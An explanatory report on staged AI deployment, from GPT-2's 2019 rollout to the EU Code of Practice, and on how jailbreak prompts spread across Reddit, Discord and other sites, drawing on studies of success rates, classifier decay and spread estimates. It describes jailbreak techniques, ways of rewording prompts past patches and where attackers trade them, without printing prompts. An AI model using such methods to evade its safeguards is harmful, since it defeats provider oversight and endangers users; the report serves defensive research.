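# Staged deployment of AI features and the spread of harmful use

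## What staged deployment is, and how GPT-2 began it

Staged deployment, also called phased or gradual rollout, is the release of an AI model or feature in steps, each reaching more people or allowing more uses than the last. Software companies often release updates this way. For example, a company may send an update to a few thousand machines and wait a week for crash reports. AI providers, the companies that build models and offer them to others, also expect some users to try to cause harm with a new feature, and nobody can list in advance all the ways they might do so. By starting small, a provider hopes to discover harmful uses while few people have access, and to fix the feature before everyone else gets it.

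Each stage has a fixed set of users, called its cohort, and a fixed set of permitted uses. The provider decides how many users to include, who they are, and what they may do. The cohort might be a hundred testers or one account in every hundred. The provider can choose accounts at random, or it can give vetted access, which is limited to people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their strongest models in 2026. It can also limit how many requests users make a day, whether the model can browse the web, and whether users can upload photographs of real people. The provider can make each of these choices separately, so a feature can be open to everyone with a cap of five requests a day, or open only to forty hospitals with no cap.

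An expansion criterion is a condition that must be met before the next stage opens, for example that reviewers found fewer than a set number of harmful outputs per million. It works best if it is written down before anyone is committed to a launch date. If things go wrong, the provider can do a rollback, which means withdrawing the feature or restoring the earlier version. A rollback stops new use but doesn't affect what users have already made with the feature or learned about it.

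During a stage, providers watch largely for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives output its safeguards should block, for example by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. Many jailbreaks work for one narrow request, but a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so its user doesn't have to devise a new one each time. Providers train the model itself to refuse, and they often add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. A provider can usually retrain the classifier without changing the main model, so it is convenient to repair between stages.

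### Harm inside the cohort, and harm that spreads

A stage can limit the harm that cohort members do with the feature while only they have it. If a provider picks 1% of its users at random, and those users behave like the rest, they will do about 1% of the harm that everyone would have done in the same period. This limit is rough, because a single person can do a great deal of damage, but the provider can set it without knowing what the harm will be.

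The spread of a harmful method is another matter. A jailbreak is a piece of text. Whoever finds it can post it, and readers outside the cohort can keep it until the feature reaches them, or try it at once on models they already have. Some invented numbers show how little the 1% helps here. Suppose a service has ten million users, and one in 50,000 has both the skill and the wish to devise a universal jailbreak. A full release puts the feature in front of 200 such people, while a random 1% contains two on average. That is a hundredfold cut in the number of inventors. Yet the chance that the cohort contains at least one is still about 86%, and one is enough if the method then circulates freely. (Whether it does depends largely on the online communities where people trade jailbreaks.)

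A small random stage protects later users only if the provider learns of a jailbreak method and has a working fix before the next stage opens. Choosing who is in the stage may help more than making it smaller, because a group of forty vetted hospitals may well include nobody who wants to publish a jailbreak.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It particularly feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

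Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. The final stage came on 5 November, the day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The credibility scores in the table come from a survey that OpenAI's partners at Cornell University ran on text from the three larger models.

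| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Credibility of text, out of 10 | What OpenAI released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | A dataset of model outputs and a baseline detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 | A stronger detector |

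This staging was unusual because anyone could download each model, so every stage was open to the whole public. OpenAI did not restrict who the users were or how many there were. It varied only what they could do, by changing the size of the model. It also gave up the ability to roll back a release, because a company cannot withdraw a file from machines that already have it. The staggered release gave OpenAI time to study a weaker model in public use before it decided about a stronger one.

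OpenAI used the time for research by outside partners, four of which studied the full-size model before its release. OpenAI described their work in August. Cornell studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. A group at the University of Oregon built probes for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised collection of texts. OpenAI said that the partners' findings, and its own observation of how people used the 774-million-parameter model, would inform its next decision. It said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the released model might change the plan, but it set no threshold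 for either, so GPT-2's staged release had no firm expansion criterion.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the samples, to imitate how a propagandist would work, so the figure reflects the work of a human and a model together. In the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". By November it had credibility scores for different model sizes. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had raised the score by 0.65 points, and going from there to the full model raised it by 0.19. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model.

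That reasoning is sound for judging the harm from one more release. The 774-million-parameter model was already public and could not be recalled, so the harm from releasing a larger model is whatever that model adds. But each comparison takes the previous release as its baseline, so the total harm can grow large over several releases even if each increase looks small. Comparing neighbouring sizes also cannot settle whether text generators of this quality should be public at all.

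Detection went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while existing methods reached only the low to middle 90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the text from the largest model. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and synthetic text, about five in six of its flags will be false on a website where one article in a hundred is synthetic. Out of 10,000 articles, it will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 genuine ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only about ten genuine ones. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and that publishing it would help adversaries evade it.

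The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused by fine-tuning it on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generating synthetic propaganda for each. After nine months, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse outside research. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so and no actual cases. It is doubtful how much this shows, because a company that gives away a model has no record of what people do with it and can mostly see only what they choose to discuss in public. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

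Between February and August, while OpenAI was withholding the model, it spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the withheld model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, who replicated the model in August. A well-funded propaganda office could have done the same, so withholding the model was no obstacle to one.

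Still, the delay was at least partly real. As of OpenAI's August post, nobody had publicly released a model with the full 1,558 million parameters. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar system, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small variant of its text generator. The delay depended on rivals choosing to hold back too, and by November others had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give later developers a complete staged release as a test case.

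Many researchers had objected from the start to OpenAI withholding the model, because they could not check or reproduce results without the code and training details. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out a case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have published. It argued that the case for openness had received little careful attention, and that judging malicious use takes people from several disciplines and a knowledge of the history of related fields. OpenAI's later partnerships partly addressed the second point, though OpenAI still made the decisions.

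### From model size to hosted access

Later providers mostly stopped releasing models one size at a time and kept them on their own computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access, people use the model through a web page or app. An API (application programming interface) lets their own programs send requests to it. Solaiman reviewed models from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies, while language models under six billion parameters tended to stay open. Caution may explain the trend, but companies also keep systems closed to protect intellectual property and stay ahead of competitors, and these motives can't be separated from the trend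 alone.

A provider that hosts a model itself can admit users in batches, record what they do, cap their requests, revoke their access and roll back a release. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, and did the same with its image generator DALL·E 2 after seven months of hosted use.

Even when a provider hosts a model and keeps control of it, users can share their login details or screen with people the provider never gave access to. Solaiman also points out that people can attack a system just by sending it queries. A jailbreak requires only that, so methods of misusing a hosted model can still spread.

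A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 the company Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. It planned to offer the model on hosted servers first and later publish its weights (the learned parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can run). The weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release began. After that, the company could no longer choose who used the model, limit what they did with it or take it back. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so Stability AI would have learned little in twelve days even if it had watched closely.

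### What experts think of staging

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed specialists on staging and 26 other safety measures. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risks" for risks from the most capable models that could affect society as a whole. The survey covered four kinds: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. Participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that each measure would reduce each risk. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers in writing.

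The researchers invited 303 people, and 76 completed the survey. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so few of the people most likely to have run a staged rollout answered. The instructions told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, so the answers concern staging under ideal conditions.

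The survey's version of staging starts with few users and few applications, then widens API access "as rigorous monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety". It would also require such a staged API release before a developer could open-source a model. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures, including staging, technically feasible. However, staging was not among the eight priority measures that the study drew from the ratings and the preferred combinations. Those eight included independent audits and risk assessments before deployment, incident reporting, and the filtering of inputs and outputs.

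In their written comments, several experts praised staging for much the same reasons OpenAI had given, though others were less convinced. Those in favor said a provider can observe real effects on a small scale, notice risks it had not foreseen and adapt its safeguards before full release.

Some pointed out that bad actors can wait. An attacker who would attract attention in a small cohort can wait a few weeks until everyone has access. The version he gets will include any repairs the provider made in the meantime, but those repairs cover only what the cohort tried. If the capable attackers waited, the provider still hasn't discovered their methods.

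Another objection was that some risks appear only at larger scale or among more varied users. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a cohort of 1,000, but would affect about a hundred people in a population of ten million. A larger or longer stage helps to detect faults of that kind. It helps much less with harms that come from many people using the feature at the same time, as when synthetic articles crowd out genuine ones, because a small cohort cannot produce that effect however long the provider watches it.

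One of the comments from individual experts concerned false assurance, which seems to be the most serious problem because the other two contribute to it. A stage without incidents may mean that the feature is safe, that nobody in the cohort tried to abuse it, or that the cohort was too small to reveal the fault, and these look the same to the provider. A provider can help by adding paid attackers to the cohort, so that a lack of incidents at least follows a real attempt at abuse. Otherwise, a month without incidents makes the provider more confident without making anyone safer.

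Several experts also said that staging does not apply to open-source models, and that it achieves less if the developer plans to open the model later anyway. One worried that early access for a few creates inequality. Nine percent of the experts rated customer identity checks not feasible, and no measure had a higher share. Some wrote that state actors and other advanced attackers could get around the checks. In an earlier survey of 15 workshop participants, restrictions on user access were among the five lowest-rated measures, with the comment that it is too easy to open new accounts.

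### Staged access in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has since included staged deployment in its guidance for AI companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, helps providers comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations for these models would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

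The chapter lists staging access to the model as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside others such as filtering the training data and changing how the model behaves. The law firm BCLP describes the examples as mitigations that "may be appropriate", and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says appropriate mitigation "can include" staging, so neither treats staging as a duty.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English on the Future of Life Institute's page of that name, requires providers that sign the Code to carry out a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and determine whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the provider must add mitigations and assess the model again. Signatories must also monitor the model after release and run lighter evaluations at trigger points,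 for which the chapter suggests user access as one basis. A provider could, for example, commit to new tests whenever its user base grows tenfold. That comes close to an expansion criterion, although the provider chooses the trigger.

Signing is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may show by other means that it meets the AI Act, and the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still influence the minimum standard of practice that the rest of the world expects of AI developers. That minimum is low on staging, because a signatory can open a new model to everyone on the first day without breaking any commitment, provided that it has assessed the risks, found them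 acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models.

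## How jailbreak prompts spread between user communities

The time a provider has to fix a jailbreak before it spreads beyond the first cohort depends on how people share jailbreaks. The most detailed public record of this sharing covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online, using a collection and testing framework they named JailbreakHub. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord groups, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. To choose the Discord groups, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 groups with the most members, and kept those with channels for collecting prompts.

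The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. From r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three Reddit forums, they took posts tagged as jailbreaks or bypasses, and from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum dedicated to jailbreaks, they took every post that contained a prompt. They counted 1,405 jailbreaks, or 9.3% of the collection.

As a check, three people each labelled a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). This shows that people can tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't show that the users' tags were right. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts from JailbreakHub's data, a larger set than the original 1,405, and confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. They discarded more than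 a thousand, all from the website FlowGPT, as role-play stories written to draw out explicit text. Such a story may still be a jailbreak, but people can't reuse it for other requests, so it matters less for the spread of harm.

### Families of similar prompts

People often alter a jailbreak before they pass it on, so a count of exact copies would miss much of the spread. Shen and colleagues therefore compared all 1,405 jailbreaks pair by pair using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them, to divide the prompts into 131 groups.

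The researchers use "communities" to mean families of similar texts, not the groups of people who share them. A family can pass through several forums, any of which can host dozens of other families. The 131 families do not correspond to 131 distinct techniques, because two people who have the same idea and word it differently will end up in different families. The number also depends on the threshold of 0.5, and a stricter or looser one would have changed it.

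About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two of the 14 sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families may have spread because they worked, but their tests support this only in part. Prompts from the 11 largest families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from smaller families. Of the prompts tested, 27% of those from the largest families worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from smaller families. A provider that judged jailbreaks by how far they had spread would therefore have missed some of the most effective ones.

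### Who shared them, and where

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. These 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts and supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks, assuming none of their prompts overlapped. The busiest account shared 36 prompts in three Discord groups over 250 days, and its owner quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Someone with a separate account on each platform would be counted as several occasional contributors, so the real concentration is probably higher.

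Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. The other two websites in the study had no prompts dated after June, so these later website prompts all came from FlowGPT. Because Piet and colleagues discarded so much of FlowGPT's material, some of the apparent migration may be growth in explicit role-play rather than a move by the people who build universal jailbreaks.

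### Success rates in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models of the time, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They used 30 questions per category and five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, and asked each question with each prompt five times, for 107,250 samples. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best. The first figure is high because the categories included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model mostly answered without a jailbreak. For illegal activity alone, the three figures were 5%, 52% and 100%.

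Five jailbreak prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the earliest had been online for over 240 days. A company that searched for such prompts might have found it much sooner.

Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could still jailbreak every leading model, but that doing so had become much harder on some of them. In six months, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for certain models. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. These figures are for models that providers have long since replaced. Sharing may become more important as jailbreaks take longer to build, because fewer people can build their own.

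### Which prompts people choose

Posts show which prompts people shared, but a provider would also like to know which ones others adopted. Piet and colleagues tried to estimate this from votes on JailbreakChat, a website that listed universal jailbreaks and let users vote each one up or down. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 and tracked the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) of 76 prompts.

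Their model has two kinds of user. Novices want any prompt that works and are most likely to come across the well-known ones, so they choose by total votes. Experienced users follow the latest discussion and choose whatever is gaining votes. If $v_i$ is the net vote count of prompt $i$, and $dv_i/dt$ is the rate at which that count is changing, each prompt gets a weight $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_i = \max(v_i,\ 0) \quad \text{for a novice}$$

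$$\phi_i = \max\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt},\ 0\right) \quad \text{for an experienced user}$$

With $m$ prompts on the site, either kind of user picks prompt $i$ with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

$$P(i) = \frac{\phi_i}{\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_m}$$

Here is an invented example with three prompts.

| Prompt | Net votes | Change per day | Chance that a novice picks it | Chance that an experienced user picks it |
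|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −3 | 60% | 0% |
| B | 300 | +5 | 30% | 25% |
| C | 100 | +15 | 10% | 75% |

If the votes keep changing at these rates for 20 days, A will have 540 and the others 400 each. A novice will then pick C about 30% of the time, three times as often as before. Experienced users move first, and novices follow some weeks later. If real users behave like this, a provider that notices C early can block it before most people try it.

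Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 uses by drawing ten prompts for each day, with an even chance of using the rule for novices or the rule for experts. They assumed both this even split and the link between votes and use. Votes may not reflect use, because JailbreakChat showed the most popular prompts at the top, which probably brought them more votes, and because a person planning a crime has little reason to log in and vote. The researchers also ignored votes cast before each prompt's peak day, so their data can't show how a prompt spread while few people knew about it, which is when a provider would most like to catch it.

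### How detectors age

Piet and colleagues used the simulation to test whether a safety classifier keeps working as jailbreaks change. They combined the simulated uses with the 900 jailbreaks they had confirmed from JailbreakHub and added 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. A classifier trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. A provider that widens access in stages over most of a year should therefore retest its classifier before each expansion.

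Retraining the classifier every week, rather than training it once, raised the share of jailbreaks it caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%. In both cases, the researchers set it to flag no more than one harmless request in a thousand. The retraining needed no new human labels because the classifier's own verdicts on the week's prompts served as labels for the next version, and human labels did no better.

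The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of this data instead of a month's worth, and retrained the classifier only once a month, it did hardly better than one they never retrained.

It also depends on jailbreaks changing slowly, which the dataset may exaggerate. About three-quarters of the dataset's jailbreaks are repeated draws from the same 76 texts, each with a different harmful request attached, and the novice rule keeps older, popular jailbreaks in the sample for months. The classifier did much worse on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were new to it. Among the attacks that produced a harmful answer, it caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other.

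Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, for new methods like these. It takes a prompt that has just drawn a harmful answer and combines it with ten other harmful requests to test whether the prompt unblocks those as well. It caught 79% of one unfamiliar kind and 51% of the other. It misses more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained classifier does, but it would suit an early stage, when the provider is looking for methods that nobody has listed yet.

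### PrompTrend and the scoring of adoption

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, monitored Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub for jailbreaks from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts: 85 from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewritten versions on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

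Only 2.0% of the attempts clearly succeeded, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 45% drew answers that were neither a plain refusal nor full compliance. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 68.5% from 2023, because the two teams chose their prompts differently and some of the 71 rewritings may have spoiled prompts that originally worked.

Gasmi and colleagues also designed a risk score out of 100. It has six parts, of which harm potential and technical sophistication carry 20% each. The other four carry 15% each: adoption by the community, effectiveness across different models, persistence after companies respond, and speed of spread. Persistence and speed require repeated measurements, and the study took a single snapshot. The score that the researchers actually calculated had three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

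$$\text{score} = 0.33 \times \text{harm} + 0.33 \times \text{sophistication} + 0.33 \times \text{adoption}$$

The researchers measured adoption by how much people engaged with the prompt online. A prompt rated 60 for harm, 30 for sophistication and 45 for adoption would score 44.6, which they class as moderate. If its inventor shared the same prompt with only a few friends, so that adoption was zero, it would score 29.7, which they class as low. The score will therefore underrate a dangerous method that circulates in private, because it can include only adoption that leaves public traces. There are still good reasons to count adoption, and some later severity ratings do so by including how easily people can find a technique.

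The formula leaves out technical success, which the researchers used afterwards to check the score. Prompts in the moderate class succeeded about 1.5 times as often as those in the low class. But the researchers had moved the class boundaries after finding that some higher-scoring prompts did worse than lower-scoring ones. They would need a fresh set of prompts to show that the new boundaries hold.

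### The path of a technique

None of these studies tracked a single technique all the way from invention to patch, but together their findings suggest a path of six steps. Real techniques can skip or repeat steps.

1. Discovery (inferred). Someone finds a wording that works. The datasets begin with the first post that researchers could see, so they don't show how long the inventor waited or how many others had already found the same thing.

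2. Private sharing (measured in part). Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost prompts on public platforms, so as to avoid detection. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. These were groups that the researchers could join, and smaller or more careful groups may keep a method for longer.

3. Public posting (measured). Jailbreaks in 2023 usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first, and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. A provider that watched only the websites would have given up about three weeks. Late in the year some families appeared on FlowGPT and nowhere else, so the order was not fixed.

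4. Copying and variation (measured for texts, inferred for people). The earliest large family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants turned up in other forums and Discord groups about a month later. Similar wording suggests copying but can't prove who copied whom. Nor did anyone count how many readers took up each prompt, so these data don't directly give a reproduction number, the average number of new users to whom one adopter passes a technique.

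5. Transfer to other models (measured in tests). Prompts written for ChatGPT often worked elsewhere in 2023, and the best of them succeeded in 91% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2. In the PrompTrend tests, only 16.9% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. Transfer may have become harder, although the two tests measured different things. Where it still works, a new feature can meet a ready-made jailbreak on its first day.

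6. Patching (effect measured, cause inferred). The average success of prompts from the large families on GPT-3.5 fell from 67% on the June 2023 version to 10% on the November version. The new version refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against the prompts themselves. It was easy to get around, since light rewording raised the success of the best prompt from 48% to as much as 86%. A patch of this kind sends people back to making variations.

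Providers can't patch jailbreaks they don't know about. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements. The article calls for public reporting channels and, later, an independent clearing house that would forward reports to every affected company. During a staged deployment, the provider could at least give the cohort a public reporting channel from the first day. Without one, a well-meaning user who finds a jailbreak may only be able to share it on a forum.

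### From posts to actual use

A forum post doesn't show how many people, if any, used the jailbreak it contains. Conversation logs are better evidence of use. In the WildChat sample, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks, or about one in 365 requests. That is probably an undercount, because they read only the roughly 1,200 requests to which their test model had given a toxic answer.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied over 2 million real conversations from jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots. They measured how complex the jailbreak attempts were, using features such as the variety of words. We can't tell from complexity alone whether a user invented a prompt or copied it from a forum.

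Tracing how jailbreak prompts spread between user communities would require matching the prompts in usage logs to earlier public posts. Privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from seeing most of the traffic, but a provider could match them using its own logs. It could then measure how many days pass between when a prompt is posted and when someone first tries it, and set the length of its deployment stages accordingly.

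### After the closure of the Reddit forum

Some of the public record has since disappeared. On 18 December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a source for JailbreakHub. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and over 229,000 when it closed, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. In its notice, Reddit cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. X also changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts.

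There is little evidence of where the forum's users went. PiunikaWeb reported that they were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but gave no figures or source for either claim. The report is plausible, since Discord was already a centre for sharing jailbreaks. If it is true, the closure probably made jailbreaks harder for novices to find, while more committed users moved to places that are harder for researchers and providers to monitor. Providers would then face fewer casual attempts but might learn of new methods later.

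Jailbreakers use different platforms for different purposes, according to Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. He told IT Brew, in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, that people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord. Sellers offer their products on the messaging service Telegram. X is used for promotion and often leads people to Discord, though Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

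Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a similar movement among 4chan users who make sexual images of real people with AI. Their conversations often moved from 4chan to more private services, including Telegram and Discord. This shows that users of an open board will move to closed channels when they want less attention, though it doesn't show that jailbreak prompts take the same route.

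It is hard to tell whether jailbreaks discussed in closed channels work. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), published by the security company on 16 June, describes talk of alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, one week after their release. ZeroFox also found people on a Telegram channel offering jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The company warns that it can't always verify its information independently. Because a seller can advertise a jailbreak that doesn't work, the provider has to obtain the prompt and test it on its own model.

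## Estimating how fast a technique spreads

The reproduction number from epidemiology, R, can also measure how many new users or communities an average adopter passes a jailbreak to. Each round of adopters is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1, in which case the jailbreak eventually stops spreading, although it may reach some people first.

In the simplest epidemic model, R is the rate at which one adopter passes the technique on, multiplied by the time it stays in use. Epidemiologists write the first as $\beta$. They express the second through a recovery rate $\gamma$, so that the average time in use is $1/\gamma$:

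$$R = \beta \times \frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

Someone who uses a jailbreak for ten days and passes it to one new person every five days will pass it to two people, which gives an R of 2. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) describes R as the product of duration, opportunity, the probability of transmission and susceptibility. A provider can shorten the duration with a patch, reduce opportunities by banning accounts that post jailbreaks, and reduce susceptibility by limiting access, so that fewer people can use a jailbreak they are told about.

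Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that R counts how many new cases each case causes, not how quickly it causes them. In the simple model, the number of adopters grows at a daily rate of $\gamma(R-1)$. With an R of 2.4, that number doubles about every five days if each person uses the technique for ten days, and twice a day if each person uses it for one day. After a week, the first technique would have fewer than three times as many users as it started with, while the second would have about 18,000 times as many if there were still enough people left to adopt it. R also leaves out severity, so a provider may have more to fear from a method for making a weapon with an R of 0.5 than from a rude joke with an R of 5.

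R also varies with the setting, because people in different places and periods mix differently. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found plausible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. An estimate from one online platform may therefore be a poor guide to another.

### Mentions of capabilities on Moltbook

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) estimates R for Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. The researchers collected 370,737 posts that 46,872 agents wrote over 12 days. They searched the posts for mentions of 47 capabilities and found that 18,350 agents had mentioned them, across 1,818 communities. They classed 29 as benign (Python, for example), 11 as dual-use (trading and automation) and seven as risky. The risky ones included software exploits and prompt injection, which means manipulating an agent into ignoring its instructions, often through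 text it reads while working.

A community became active in their model once at least one of its agents mentioned a capability. It became susceptible again when the discussion stopped, and it could later return to being active. To get R straight from this model, one would measure how many new communities each active community sets off per day, and how many days it stays active. The researchers didn't estimate these two rates separately. They used a shortcut that needs only $f$, the share of the 18,350 agents that had mentioned the capability by the end of the 12 days:

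$$R = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

By then, 1,586 agents, or 8.6%, had mentioned prompt injection, which gives R = 1.09. The researchers took this to mean that new communities picked up the topic faster than existing ones dropped it. But the formula gives a value above 1 as soon as a single agent mentions a topic, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. R only restates the 8.6%, and it would be the same if mentions had peaked on the second day and faded since.

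The formula comes from the state in which new infections and recoveries balance. As *Patterns of genetic variation in populations of infectious agents* explains, the share infected at that point is $1 - 1/R$, and solving for R gives the shortcut. That share is the number infected at one moment. The researchers put in everyone who had ever mentioned the topic, on a new platform with no sign of having settled down. They also counted agents, although their model describes communities. The same formula gives different answers for prompt injection depending on what one counts:

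| What one counts | Share that mentioned injection | R from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that mentioned any of the 47 capabilities | 1,586 of 18,350 (8.6%) | 1.09 |
| All agents in the data | 1,586 of 46,872 (3.4%) | 1.04 |
| Communities | 288 of 1,818 (15.8%) | 1.19 |

The estimates of $R$ for whole categories were 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones. The dual-use estimate is based on the 71.7% of agents that mentioned at least one of the 11 dual-use capabilities, so it is not the $R$ of any single capability. It also depends heavily on the formula. If each agent could take up a topic only once, and the spread had ended, the usual formula would be $R = -\ln(1-f)/f$, which gives 1.76 for the same data.

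The researchers also tested whether the mentions were spreading by shuffling their timestamps 1,000 times and comparing the results with the real order. Chance was unlikely to produce the timing of mentions of benign and dual-use capabilities, but it could explain the timing for risky capabilities, including prompt injection (p = 0.993). Even the benign and dual-use patterns could have come from people giving their agents similar instructions. The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, according to Fortune (2026), so a few owners could produce a burst of mentions.

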